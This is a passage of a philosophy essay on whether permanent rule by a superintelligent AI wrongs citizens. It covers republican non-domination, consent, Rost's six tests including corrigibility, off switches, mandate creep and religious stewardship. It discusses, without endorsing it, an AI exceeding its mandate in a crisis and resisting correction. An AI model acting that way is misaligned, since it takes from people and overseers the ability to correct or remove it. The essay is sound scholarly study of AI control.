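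Even where Raz's argument applies, it doesn't justify all the power the AI has in the test case. The taxpayer has reason to follow the tax office as long as its estimates are better than hers, but that gives her no reason to want the office to command the army or be impossible to abolish. A citizen could accept Raz's argument, follow the AI's advice on every subject, and still object that nobody could stop the AI if its advice got worse.

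A defender of AI rule can answer that people often ignore good advice. Suppose a democracy with an excellent AI adviser still makes mistakes that kill 1,000 people a year, all of whom would live if the AI made the decisions. People who think democracy is valuable only for its results will ask what could justify those deaths. According to Stilz, Allen Buchanan holds that a state may exercise power if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights and respects those rights in the process. He wants democratic procedures where the institutions for them exist, but accepts that a state without them can sometimes be legitimate. A theory based only on rights protection would imply that nothing is wrong in the test case.

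Some arguments for democracy rest on its results. Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group of people, deliberating together, makes better decisions than any individual expert. But Rost doubts that such a group would also decide better than a mind quite unlike a human one. If the AI did decide better, the argument from results would favour rule by the AI.

The 1,000 deaths are a reason to think that self-government might sometimes have to give way, but they don't show that nobody is wronged when it does. To show that, people who care only about results must also accept the perfect colony, and Stilz expects that the committed ones will. They can add that real colonies were so cruel and racist that people shouldn't trust their reactions to an imaginary colony that is kind. This worry is reasonable but has less force against the Libyan example, which leaves out the cruelty and discrimination.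 Many people will still object to that annexation, though probably much less strongly than they object to Leopold's Congo. This suggests that losing self-government is a real wrong but only a small part of what was wrong with colonial rule.

### Equal and powerless

Other philosophers defend democracy as a way for people to treat one another as equals. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. If a society ignores one woman's opinions, she has reason to suspect that it also neglects her interests. An AI that ignored everybody's opinions would not single her out. She might still wonder whether it weighed her interests equally with other people's, and Rost points out that she might have no way to tell. But if the AI could somehow show everyone that it was fair, it would meet much of Christiano's requirement.

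Viehoff thinks that arguments from equality often fail to distinguish two ideals. One is a society without castes, in which nobody has a lower status than anyone else. That ideal rules out some justifications for unequal power, such as noble birth, but does not require equal power. The other ideal is friendship, which requires roughly equal power. If one friend always chooses the holiday because she pays for it, or because she thinks she has better taste, the friends are not relating as equals. But it is doubtful whether millions of strangers can relate as friends do, and if they can, doing so depends on their attitudes.

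Neither ideal gives the citizens much of a complaint against the AI. The AI creates no castes among them. And two friends who let a computer choose all their holidays are still equals, though they may miss planning the trips together.

Kolodny's theory has the same implication. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that the point of democracy is to realise a kind of autonomy or self-government. Sparks and Jayaram explain that he distinguishes "positive" procedures, such as voting, in which people have equal influence, from "merely equal" ones, such as a lottery for military service, in which nobody has any. He generally sees a reason to prefer the second kind, because an interest group can capture a vote and put itself above everyone else. An AI that decided everything by itself would be a merely equal procedure. It might protect people from one another's influence better than a real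 democracy, in which the rich can buy advertising and lobbyists.

These defences of democracy explain how people should share political power if they have it, but not why they should have it. Prison inmates can be equal to one another and still have no say in how the prison is run. Someone who objects to everyone being equally powerless has to appeal to control, as Pettit does, or to the value of making institutions together, as Stilz does. Equality becomes relevant again if some people have more say than others over how the AI system works, or if the system gives some people's requests more weight.

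One egalitarian idea does apply even when all humans are equally powerless. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's proposal that a judge and a defendant belong to one democratic community partly because each could have been in the other's place. The judge can then regard the sentence as a rule the community has imposed on itself, which happens to apply to someone else this time. An AI judge will never be a defendant, so its sentences cannot have this meaning, even if they are fair.

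Sparks and Jayaram doubt that the possibility of changing places is enough for democracy. They imagine a society that picks its rulers at random in childhood and lets them rule for life. Anyone could have been picked, but it would be hard to call the result democratic. The possibility of changing places might still be necessary, but then human courts would have a problem as well, because most judges are much better off than the defendants they sentence and few of them will ever be on trial.

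## Could consent or safeguards make AI rule acceptable?

The citizens of the test case drifted into AI rule without deciding on it. Suppose instead that they debated it openly for two years and then held a referendum, in which ninety per cent of adults voted in favour. Everyone understood that the system would run the courts and security forces, and that nobody could overrule it afterwards. According to a maxim of Roman law, nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has agreed to, so the vote might seem to remove any complaint.

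The citizens could instead try to keep the system under control through courts, elections or a working off switch. These safeguards are meant to reduce the system's power, whereas consent is meant to make that power acceptable without reducing it.

### Voting for a master

Pettit argues against relying on consent in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, using the example of a foreigner who could live in Rome by agreeing to become someone's slave. He agreed more or less willingly and got what he wanted, but he then had a master. Republicans conclude that agreeing to be in someone's power does not make a person any less subject to it. On this view, a citizen who voted for AI rule would be as unfree under it as one who voted against it.

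Mill also discusses selling oneself into slavery in *On Liberty*. He wanted to explain why English law refused to enforce such a contract, since he thought society should normally leave people's voluntary acts alone. A man's choice is evidence that he finds the result at least bearable, and he can usually look after his own good better than others can. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices in a single act. Remaining a slave a year later is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom".

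Mill's would-be slave stays free because no court will enforce his agreement. If the voters in the referendum regret their decision, however, they can ask only courts run by the AI to release them.

Mill extends the point well beyond slavery. He doubts that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should deny people all freedom to back out, and he cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time. He also accepts that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom. His argument could therefore allow a ten-year trial of AI rule, but not a permanent handover.

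### The right to hand over power

Respecting people's choices seems to include respecting their choice to hand over power. Adults join armies and enclosed religious orders, where a superior decides when they get up and where they live. A woman who has watched human governments for forty years might sincerely prefer to live under the AI. A republican who forbids this because it would make her unfree overrules her for her own good, which republicans object to when a benevolent master does it.

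Part of this objection succeeds, because a person can be dominated without anyone having wronged her. A boxer who agrees to a fight still gets hit, but his opponent does not assault him. The woman who voted for AI rule has a master, but it is hard to say who has wronged her. The Roman slave contract doesn't settle the matter, since it shows only that the foreigner is unfree. Republicans should probably concede that informed consent removes, or at least greatly weakens, the complaint of the people who gave it. Their collective complaint is weaker too, because they exercised self-government in giving it up.

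But a boxer can stop the fight, soldiers can leave when their term ends, and the law will not force a nun to return to her convent. If the woman changes her mind at seventy and cannot withdraw, her vote is a poor reason to tell her she has no complaint. Mill's argument explains why, since her vote was evidence of what she wanted then, and she cannot act on what she wants now.

### People who never agreed

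One adult in ten voted against the AI. Philosophers who wanted to base government on consent usually dealt with dissenters by supposing that everyone had earlier agreed to accept majority decisions. As Pettit explains, Hobbes then let the majority hand its power to a monarch, Locke thought a majority could always rise up and take the power back, and Rousseau thought the people should never hand it over. No real population has unanimously made the earlier agreement, so the dissenters need not accept that they are bound by it.

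Rousseau also suggested that when everyone votes with the common good in mind, those who lose were mistaken about what they themselves wanted as members of the people. Pettit sees no reason for the minority to believe this, especially if they suspect that the majority voted for its own interests. A dissenter who distrusts the AI would suspect this if their neighbours voted for it because it promised lower taxes.

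Losing a vote does not normally give people a master, because they can campaign to reverse the result. In the referendum, the majority used its share of power to end everyone's share, so the losing side no longer had that option. Mill writes that a person should be free to do as he likes in his own concerns, but not when he acts for someone else "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". He was thinking of husbands and fathers, but the point also applies to these voters, who could give up their own protection against domination but had no right to give up their neighbours'.

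If the dissenters could emigrate, staying might count as a kind of consent. Pettit accepts this in principle, but only if an undominated country exists and would let them in. If only one country adopted AI rule, it could help its dissenters by negotiating a right for them to settle elsewhere. That right would not help them if the system's power reached across borders, as many people expect a superintelligence's would.

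Later generations have even less connection with the vote. Suppose that every adult voted, that there are equal numbers of adults at each age from 18 to 79, and that everyone dies at 80. After 28 years, 34 of the 62 age groups that voted are still alive, so the people who voted yes make up 0.9 × 34/62, or about 49%, of adults. After 62 years, nobody who voted is still alive.

A supporter of the referendum can reply that nobody now alive voted for the American constitution either. If a government needed the consent of everyone living under it, hardly any government would be acceptable. This is a good reply to people who think consent makes governments legitimate, but Pettit isn't one of them. In his view, history has left us with states that nobody can now undo, so citizens can't complain merely about being born into one, only about having no share in controlling it. Americans born this year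 will be able to vote, sue the government and campaign to amend the constitution, whereas children born under the AI will not be able to change who rules them.

Pettit briefly considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever the citizens might wish. He doubts it could adjust the law to keep up with changes in culture, technology and people's interests. This objection is weak if the robot is superintelligent. His stronger objection is that unless people can question and decide whether to keep the robot, later generations will be subject to the will of those who installed it.

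### Changing their minds

A generation can make irreversible decisions without dominating its descendants. If it floods a valley to build a reservoir, its descendants can never farm there, but that doesn't put them in anyone's power. Handing over government to AI is different because it settles who will make all later decisions.

The constitution could require a new referendum on AI rule every ten years. This would not reduce domination if the system could ignore the result. Even if the system had to step down, the citizens might be unable to govern without it. After forty years of AI rule, perhaps no one under seventy would ever have served as a judge or drawn up a government budget.

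Mill described a similar problem in very efficient bureaucracies. If the ablest people all work for the government, the public lacks the practical experience to criticise or check it. In Russia, he wrote, the Czar could send any one official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials as a body. After a revolution, a new ruler would give orders to the same bureaucracy, because nobody else could do its work. Citizens who wanted to be able to end AI rule would therefore have to keep training human judges and administrators and let them handle some real cases, even though the AI would decide those cases better.

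### What republicans want instead of consent

In 1766, after American complaints, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the colonies, but also passed the Declaratory Act, in which it claimed full power to make laws binding the Americans. The tax was gone, but Parliament could bring it back whenever it liked. Pettit quotes the radical writer Richard Price, who argued that people under a master's power are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated", and that this is as true of communities as of individuals. The AI in the test case has the kind of power that Parliament claimed.

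To avoid domination, republicans want citizens to be able to contest particular decisions, share influence over the government equally, and remove it. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains that citizens can contest decisions only to the extent that they can pressure policymakers to reconsider, so a right to complain is not enough. In its British example, opponents of a government bill won a hollow victory, because the government had a compliant majority in the House of Commons and could force the bill through without responding to their arguments.

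For Pettit, equal influence means that everyone has the same access to the system and that the system imposes limits on government that everyone is ready to accept. He describes a committee whose members have to defend their proposals with reasons relevant to everybody. A member who could say only that a new road would suit her own constituents would lose the others' respect. An AI that heard everybody's reasons would meet Pettit's condition of equal influence only if those reasons could constrain it.

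Being able to remove the AI matters even if nobody ever tries. Pettit thinks that citizens who object to a legitimate government's decisions should work within the system, which can include civil disobedience. If the government dominates them, they may try to replace the system itself, unless doing so would cause too much harm. People living under the AI would therefore be permitted to overthrow it, but the permission would be worthless because they would fail.

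### Rost's six tests

Rost's April 2026 paper examines whether a superintelligence could meet conditions like these. The AI he imagines has much less authority than the one in the test case. It has a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and it at least tries to do that job. Human governments keep all other powers, have a legal right to suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically.

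Rost sets six tests, and a proposal is inadequate if it fails any of them. He applies each test first to a human institution, then to the superintelligence.

| Test | Main question | Human example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Fails, but technical progress might help |
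| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and direct what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it have only the powers that lower levels of government cannot use effectively? | National parliaments in the European Union | Fails, but better institutions might help |
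| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Central banks are a useful comparison because they make decisions that few voters or politicians could make as well. Legislators read a bank's published minutes, question its governor and have a say in choosing the next one. If the minutes are vague, legislators can press the governor for details. With help from their own economists, they can also judge whether the bank is meeting its inflation target.

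Rost argues that a superintelligence would weaken all these checks together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the superintelligence's work. Suppose each of three checks misses one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one abuse in a thousand. If they fail for the same reason, they could all miss the same one in ten, and three checks would be no better than one. If Rost is right, adding more committees of the same kind would not solve the problem.

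The Roman dictatorship shows how people can get emergency powers back. The Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to protect the constitution, which he had no authority to change. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the system worked as long as the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, partly because the rules for granting them are stronger than the rules for ending them. A superintelligence would have a much greater advantage over its overseers than Cincinnatus had over other Romans, and they might have no way to punish it.

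Rost thinks two of the failures need new political theory. The legitimacy failure concerns John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires governments to justify their power in terms that all citizens can assess. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it.

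AI rule fails to secure non-domination because the AI is so much more capable than the people it rules. Rost argues that republican theorists have never had to explain what it means to contest the decisions of such a ruler, because they developed their theory for rulers and citizens with roughly similar minds.

The legitimacy failure is less certain than Rost suggests, because people can often check an answer they could not have found. An AI might discover a design for a flood barrier in a way no engineer could follow, then defend it with calculations that engineers could test. Rost replies that an AI restricted to reasons people can follow would lose its advantage. That is plausible for deciding whether to trust a rival country's peace offer, since nobody could check the answer until it was too late, but less plausible for the flood barrier. Rost accepts that if the obstacle is a lack of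 tools for reading the AI's reasoning, the legitimacy failure is a technical problem. The non-domination failure would remain, because people can understand a decision and still be unable to stop it.

### Are the tests rigged?

Rost takes his tests from theories that expect people to understand and control their rulers. He applies them to an AI he defines as far more capable than any human, so the definition may seem to guarantee that the AI fails.

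Part of his defence is that the tests give varied results for human institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test, while sentencing scores partly fail the legitimacy test. This does not answer the objection, because a handwritten exam would also pass some people and fail others, yet it would fail every machine without a hand, however good its answers.

Rost also proposes to state the theories' commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with the test. This is a better defence, at least for non-domination. Republicans value contestation because people who can contest decisions effectively are not at their ruler's mercy, and not only because it is a sign that a government makes good decisions. If people cannot contest a superintelligence's decisions, it fails to give them the protection that the test checks for. But someone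 who judges governments only by their results has no reason to accept the test, and Rost's paper will not persuade her to.

### Advice and narrow mandates

The Wisconsin court allowed the risk score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. A whole government could work this way, with an AI making recommendations and humans deciding. This formally meets all the republican conditions, because officials keep their powers and citizens keep their control over officials. Whether it meets them in practice depends on whether officials can still judge the AI's advice.

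Philosophers have debated this problem for personal AI advisers. Benjamin Lang proposes AI systems that learn a user's values and help her reason about what to do. Matthieu Queloz objects in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that such systems could become instruments of domination. If a user says that her values have changed, the adviser might point to 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she would find that hard to resist. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026) that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that she would find it just as hard if thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing.

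Lang is right that true evidence does not dominate anyone, because it leaves all the user's options open. But misleading evidence is a form of interference, and the user may not remember the 132 occasions well enough to check it. Her freedom therefore depends on who can change what the adviser tells her. Lang would have the adviser take in information only from its user, which would make it hard for a company to steer her, but he admits that verifying companies' compliance would be difficult. He also agrees with Queloz that the public should be able to contest the norms such systems follow.

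A parliament with an AI adviser is in a similar position. If it accepts 500 recommendations in a row because no member can tell a good one from a bad one, it still has its vote but makes little use of it. The adviser still does not dominate the country as long as parliament could reject the next recommendation and put that decision into effect without the adviser's help.

Another option is to give an AI full authority over a narrow area, such as air traffic control. Passengers could not contest a change of route, but their basic liberties would be safe, and citizens would keep control of everything else. This comes close to what republican theorists want, as long as the mandate stays narrow.

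Rost explains why limits on an AI system's mandate might not hold. Legislators who see the system doing well may vote to give it more work. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. The limits may also be unclear from the start, since air traffic, for example, is connected with weather forecasting, fuel supplies and border security.

The European Union has a procedure for resisting this kind of expansion. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity, the European Commission has to review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments used it successfully for the first time, against a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said its reason was a lack of support among national governments. It could have gone ahead despite the parliaments' objections. A limit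 on an AI's mandate would need stronger enforcement than this, by people who could tell when the AI had crossed the limit.

### Rival systems and off switches

Rost mostly discusses a single superintelligence, but he suggests that any workable proposal would need several systems that check one another. Suppose five AI systems share the government, and each can block the others. If one turned hostile, the other four could block it, which would make the government more resilient and protect people against some disasters.

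Republicans have favoured divided power since ancient Rome, but they have also wanted the authorities to answer to the people. Citizens who could not block any of the five systems would be like Simpson's slave with three masters, safe only while enough of their masters stayed kind. They would have more control if a human parliament had to settle any question the systems disagreed on before the systems could act, but citizens would still have no say when all five agreed.

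An off switch gives people a way to remove the ruler, provided that it works. For Rost, that requires a system that either chooses to accept correction or is unable to prevent it. If it chooses to, people still depend on its goodwill, and nobody has shown how to make a superintelligence unable to. (The earlier difficulty about "would not" and "could not" arises again here.)

It also matters who controls the off switch. If a company's directors control it, citizens may have exchanged an artificial master for several human ones. If an elected parliament controls it, citizens share the power to remove the AI, but turning off the whole system is too crude a remedy for a woman who objects to one decision about her land. She needs a court that can reverse that decision and leave the rest of the system running. It must also be possible to turn the system off without doing great harm. Parliament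 would be very reluctant to use the switch if doing so would cut power to every hospital.

An AI would meet the republican conditions if it had a reliable off switch under democratic control, and if there were independent courts and enough trained people to take over its work. But an AI that people could overrule and dismiss would be something like an excellent civil service. Safeguards good enough to satisfy republicans would therefore prevent AI rule rather than make it acceptable. Their drawback is that people who can reject the AI's decisions will sometimes reject good ones.

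### What companies and campaigners want

AI companies often promise to keep humans in control, but they may be concerned about safety, self-rule or both. One test is whether they would still want humans in control if engineers proved that the system would never turn against anyone.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reports this as part of a warning about catastrophe, so the engineers' proof would answer much of that concern. The same month, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, Microsoft set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, as the AI in the test case already does.

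In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, go further. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

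This looks like a concern for self-rule, since perfect alignment should already have removed most of the danger. But the measures they suggest mainly concern capability and safety. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first safeguards would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Neither shows whether people could overrule a model, and people might be able to monitor a system that they cannot stop.

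Republicans would also want to know who sets the limits. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Similarly, in 2023 they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted the limits and goals of such systems to be decided democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In August 2026, Altman told an interviewer that he feared a handful of companies or people might control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

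But their new proposal relies on an agreement among AI companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one didn't. If the public's only protection is that the companies keep their word, people will control the future only with the companies' permission.

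Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has instead proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block the training or release of a model. This is closer to what republicans ask for, because citizens can replace the government responsible for the law. It would still need testers who can judge the models.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, combines the two concerns. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists disempowerment and the loss of freedom and dignity among the campaign's concerns, along with extinction.

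The signatories emphasise different parts of the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, given the risk of human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, objects that the developers have not asked humanity whether their work is acceptable. Proof of safety would address Russell's concern, and a favourable vote might address Aguirre's. A republican would still object if people could not later remove the system they had voted for.

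In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because the question combined safety and control, the result does not show how many people would object to a safe AI that they could not overrule. The statement is similarly unclear. If "controllably" means only that the developers can control the system, brief public support could satisfy the remaining condition, and the statement would not guarantee later generations any way to reverse the decision.

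## What do religious ideas of dominion and stewardship add?

If every adult knowingly voted for AI rule and never regretted it, republicans would have little to object to. Some religious believers would still object. They believe God gave people authority over the earth to use on his behalf, so even a unanimous vote could not entitle people to give it away.

### The image of a king

In the first chapter of Genesis, God decides to make humanity "in our image" and to let them rule over the fish, the birds, the livestock and all the earth. He makes them male and female, blesses them, and tells them to have children, fill the earth and subdue it. English Bibles traditionally call this rule "dominion". Psalm 8 describes a similar rule. The poet wonders why God pays any attention to humans, then answers that God has made them little less than divine and put all things under their feet.

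Genesis does not explain what the "image" is. For most of Christian history, theologians looked for a quality that humans share with God and animals lack, such as reason, conscience or an immortal soul. In *The Liberating Image?*, the Old Testament scholar J. Richard Middleton (1994) reads the image as a royal office, in which humans represent God on earth and share in his rule. He argues that the author of Genesis would hardly have thought to ask which quality sets humans apart. He reported a near consensus among Old Testament scholars for the royal reading, and in *Further Thoughts on the Imago Dei* (2014) he still called it the mainstream view.

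Much of the evidence comes from the royal setting. God creates by decree, as a king would, and seems to address a heavenly court when he says "let us make humanity". The Hebrew word for "image" can also mean an idol, which in the ancient Near East was a statue that made a god present in a particular place. Egyptian and Mesopotamian texts likewise call a king the image of a god such as Re or Marduk.

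Middleton adds a political interpretation. In the Babylonian creation story, the gods execute a rebel god and make humans from his blood to do the lower gods' hard work. The king represented the gods, so ordinary people served the gods by serving him. Middleton thinks Genesis 1 was written for Jews in exile in Babylon, and that it answered this story by giving the king's title to every man and woman. *All Humanity is the Image of God*, a blog post by RJS on Middleton's later book, quotes his phrase for this, "a genuine democratization" of royal ideology. This political interpretation is less secure than the royal reading itself, because it depends on a disputed date for the text and because Middleton says he has put the evidence together in his own way.

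Genesis does not directly address the test case, because God gives humans rule over animals and the earth there without saying who should govern humans. An AI could run the courts without taking over human rule of animals. But a government also decides what happens to rivers, farms and forests, so whoever has final authority in government has final authority over much of the earth. Middleton's interpretation provides another connection. If every human holds a royal office, God did not make anyone to be a mere subject, and a ruler whom nobody can check reduces everyone to that position.

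Other readers have drawn the opposite political lesson. In the seventeenth century, Sir Robert Filmer defended absolute monarchy by arguing that God had given Adam authority over the world and over his own children, and that kings had inherited it. Locke begins *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* by replying that Adam had no such authority, that his heirs would have had no right to it even if he had, and that after so many generations nobody could say who the rightful heir was.

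### Owners and stewards

In an influential 1967 article, the historian Lynn White Jr. traced the environmental crisis partly to the Christian belief that humans stand over the rest of nature. If dominion means mastery, the earth is there for people to use as they like. Many believers reply that dominion means stewardship. On this reading, the earth still belongs to God, and people look after it for him and must account for what they do. They point to Genesis 2, where God puts the man in a garden to "till" and "keep" it.

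*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, supports stewardship. It describes human skill as a way of caring for creation and developing it according to God's plan, and rejects trying to get everything possible out of the world.

"Subdue" and "rule" are forceful words, and the gentler verbs of Genesis 2 do not cancel their force. But the royal reading favours stewardship to some extent, because a king's representative does not own the province he governs. Middleton also argues that Christians should understand rule in the light of Jesus' teaching that leaders must serve others and not lord it over them. Locke combines elements of both readings. He takes "subdue the earth" to mean improving it by labour, and thinks a man who does so makes the land his own, but he also denies that God made anything for people to spoil or destroy.

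The dispute matters for AI because owners can usually give away what they own. A farmer may sell a field she owns, but not one she rents and has promised to look after. Someone who reads dominion as mastery could still find AI rule undignified, since it puts a tool above its makers. But they would struggle to explain why humans may not give up a power that belongs to them, because that argument needs the idea of stewardship.

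### The trustee argument

The argument compares humanity to a trustee, someone who manages property or authority for another:

1. God gave humans authority over the earth to use on his behalf.
2. Anyone who holds authority on another's behalf must answer to the giver for how they use it.
3. They may employ helpers, but they may not give the authority away for good unless the giver agrees.
4. In the test case, humans have given their authority away for good, because they cannot take it back from the AI.
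5. God has not agreed to this.
6. So humans have failed in their duty to God, even if the AI manages the earth well.

The third step rests on an old legal maxim that a delegate may not delegate. The maxim suits Middleton's account because he describes humans as "God's earthly delegates", as quoted by RJS in *No Text is an Island*.

Suppose a man leaves £100,000 for his young daughter and makes his sister the trustee. The sister may hire an investment manager, because she can check his results and dismiss him. But she has no right to sign the fund over to him irrevocably, however well he invests. If he earns 7% a year and she could have earned 4%, the fund will be worth about £197,000 after ten years instead of £148,000, and the sister will still have broken her duty to the daughter.

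The daughter might not mind the breach, though, and a sensible judge might overlook it. How serious it is depends on why the father chose his sister as trustee. If he only wanted a good return, she has arguably done what he hoped for, but if he wanted her in particular to decide what was best for his daughter, she has failed him. The trustee argument therefore depends on whether God wanted the earth managed well or wanted humans to manage it.

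The Bible gives some support to both answers. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a major teaching letter) of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV compares scientific discoveries to the talents in a parable of Jesus. A master going abroad leaves sums of money, called talents, with three servants. Two trade and double their money, but the third buries his share, and the master tells him he should at least have left it with the bankers. So the master cares about results and lets his servants rely on other people's skill. But he expects to get the money back with interest, and the AI in the test case is like a banker whom nobody can compel to return the deposit.

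The Vatican holds that only humans are moral agents, that people who use AI stay responsible for the power they delegate to it, and that it is unworthy of them to shift their responsibility onto a machine. It would therefore deny that an AI ruler could answer to God in humanity's place, as a defender of AI rule might claim. If so, a people that hands over its government to an AI still has to answer for what the government does, but can no longer influence it.

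Humans may not always be the only moral agents. An AI system capable of governing a country might also be capable of acting rightly or wrongly. It would then answer for its own conduct, but humans would still have to answer for having put it in charge.

### A duty to God and a right against a ruler

The republican complaint is based on a right that citizens have against their ruler, whereas the trustee argument is based on a duty that humans owe to God, so one can apply without the other.

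If an AI seized power in a sudden coup that nobody could have prevented, its subjects would have the full republican complaint, but they would not have failed as stewards, just as a trustee does not fail when robbers empty the safe. A unanimous and well-informed vote for AI rule would remove most of the republican complaint, because people can waive their own rights. It would not weaken the trustee argument, because only the person to whom they owe a duty can release them from it.

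The republican argument fits people born under AI rule much better than the trustee argument does. They live under a master they never accepted, but they did not hand over control and cannot take it back, so it is hard to see what duty they have broken as trustees. The trustee argument applies mainly to the generation that can still choose whether to give up control.

This argument also does not show, as it stands, that AI rule wrongs *people*. When people break a duty to God, they are the wrongdoers and God is the one wronged. To show that humans are wronged, a believer has to add that God gave the royal office to every generation, as a gift as well as a task. Parents who permanently hand this office to AI then deprive their children of something the parents had no right to give away. The children can object to this on their own behalf, and their complaint is close to the republican one.

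### Israel asks for a king

In the Bible, 1 Samuel 8 tells how the Israelites ask for a stronger ruler. The prophet Samuel is old, and the sons he made judges take bribes, so the elders ask him for a king like the ones other nations have. God tells Samuel that the people are rejecting God as their king, and has him warn them what a human king will do. He will take their sons for his army, their daughters as cooks and bakers, their best fields, and a tenth of their grain and flocks, and they will become his slaves. When they cry out for relief, God will not answer. The people still insist, and God tells Samuel to give them a king.

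The resemblance to AI rule is real, since the elders have good reason to be tired of corrupt human judges and are asking for something they may be unable to undo. But most of Samuel's warning is about conscription and confiscation, and the AI in the test case does neither. God's own objection is that the people have rejected *him*, which is different from objecting that they have given up governing themselves. (Whether God's rule would itself be domination is a separate problem.)

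A believer could say that people who trust in an all-powerful AI make the same mistake as the elders. The Vatican comes close to saying this when it warns against treating AI as a greater "Other" with which to share responsibilities. It regards that as a form of idolatry that leaves people enslaved to their own work.

But God grants the request, so the story hardly proves that he forbids every transfer of power. Middleton sets it among other passages that treat monarchy with suspicion. When the Israelites ask the war leader Gideon to found a dynasty, he refuses and tells them that God will rule them. Israel's neighbours traced kingship back to creation, but in the Bible it begins late and the nation can survive without it. Deuteronomy 17 allows a king only if he is an Israelite, does not accumulate horses, wives or gold, and studies the law so that he does not think himself better than his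 fellow Israelites.

These conditions are more useful for judging AI rule than Samuel's warning is. They permit a ruler who is one of the people and lives under the same law as everyone else. A machine that nobody can hold to the law would not qualify, even if it amassed no horses or gold.

### What nobody can give away

Locke also thought people could hand over only limited power, because they belong to God. They are God's workmanship and therefore his property, sent into the world to do his business for as long as he pleases, so they may not kill themselves. Nobody can give away more power than he has, and absolute power over a man includes the power to kill him at will. Nobody can therefore put himself under absolute power, even by consent.

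Mill objected to selling oneself into slavery because the seller gives up all his later choices, whereas Locke argued that the seller does not own what he is selling, like a tenant who tries to sell the house. Locke did allow people to accept limited kinds of service. He noted that Israelites sold themselves as servants, but argued that this was drudgery and not slavery, because the master could not kill a servant and had to free one whose eye or tooth he had knocked out.

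On this argument, the referendum on AI rule would be void even for those who voted yes. The AI would command the security forces and the courts with nobody to restrain it, so it would have the power to kill any citizen. Locke was not satisfied by a limit that no one can enforce, so it would not be enough for a supporter to reply that the voters gave the AI only the power to govern well, and that it has never killed anyone unlawfully. He objected that an absolute monarch is the judge in his own case, and that his subjects must submit whether he acts from "reason, mistake or passion". An AI that always acted from reason would still be the judge in its own case.

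Locke's second argument, from equality, is less help against a superintelligence. He thought that creatures of the same species, born with the same faculties, should not be subject to one another, and that people could use animals because animals rank below them. A superintelligence does not belong to our species and has much greater faculties, so it could try to justify ruling humans as Locke justified using animals. The argument from God's ownership blocks this justification, because people belong to God however clever their ruler is. Locke does allow that God could set one creature over others, but only by a "manifest declaration of his will", and superior intelligence is not such a declaration.

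Many modern readers will see the ban on suicide as the argument's weak point. If people may end their own lives, they have the power that Locke says they lack, and perhaps they can transfer it. Even then, each person could transfer power only over themselves.

### Subsidiarity and "disarming"

The Catholic principle of subsidiarity holds that decisions belong to the smallest or most local body able to make them well. Leo XIV derives it from the belief that every person has a calling to take charge of their own life and help shape society. Higher authorities should support families, towns and associations in doing this, rather than take their place. The state may step in where it must, but it should not replace them permanently.

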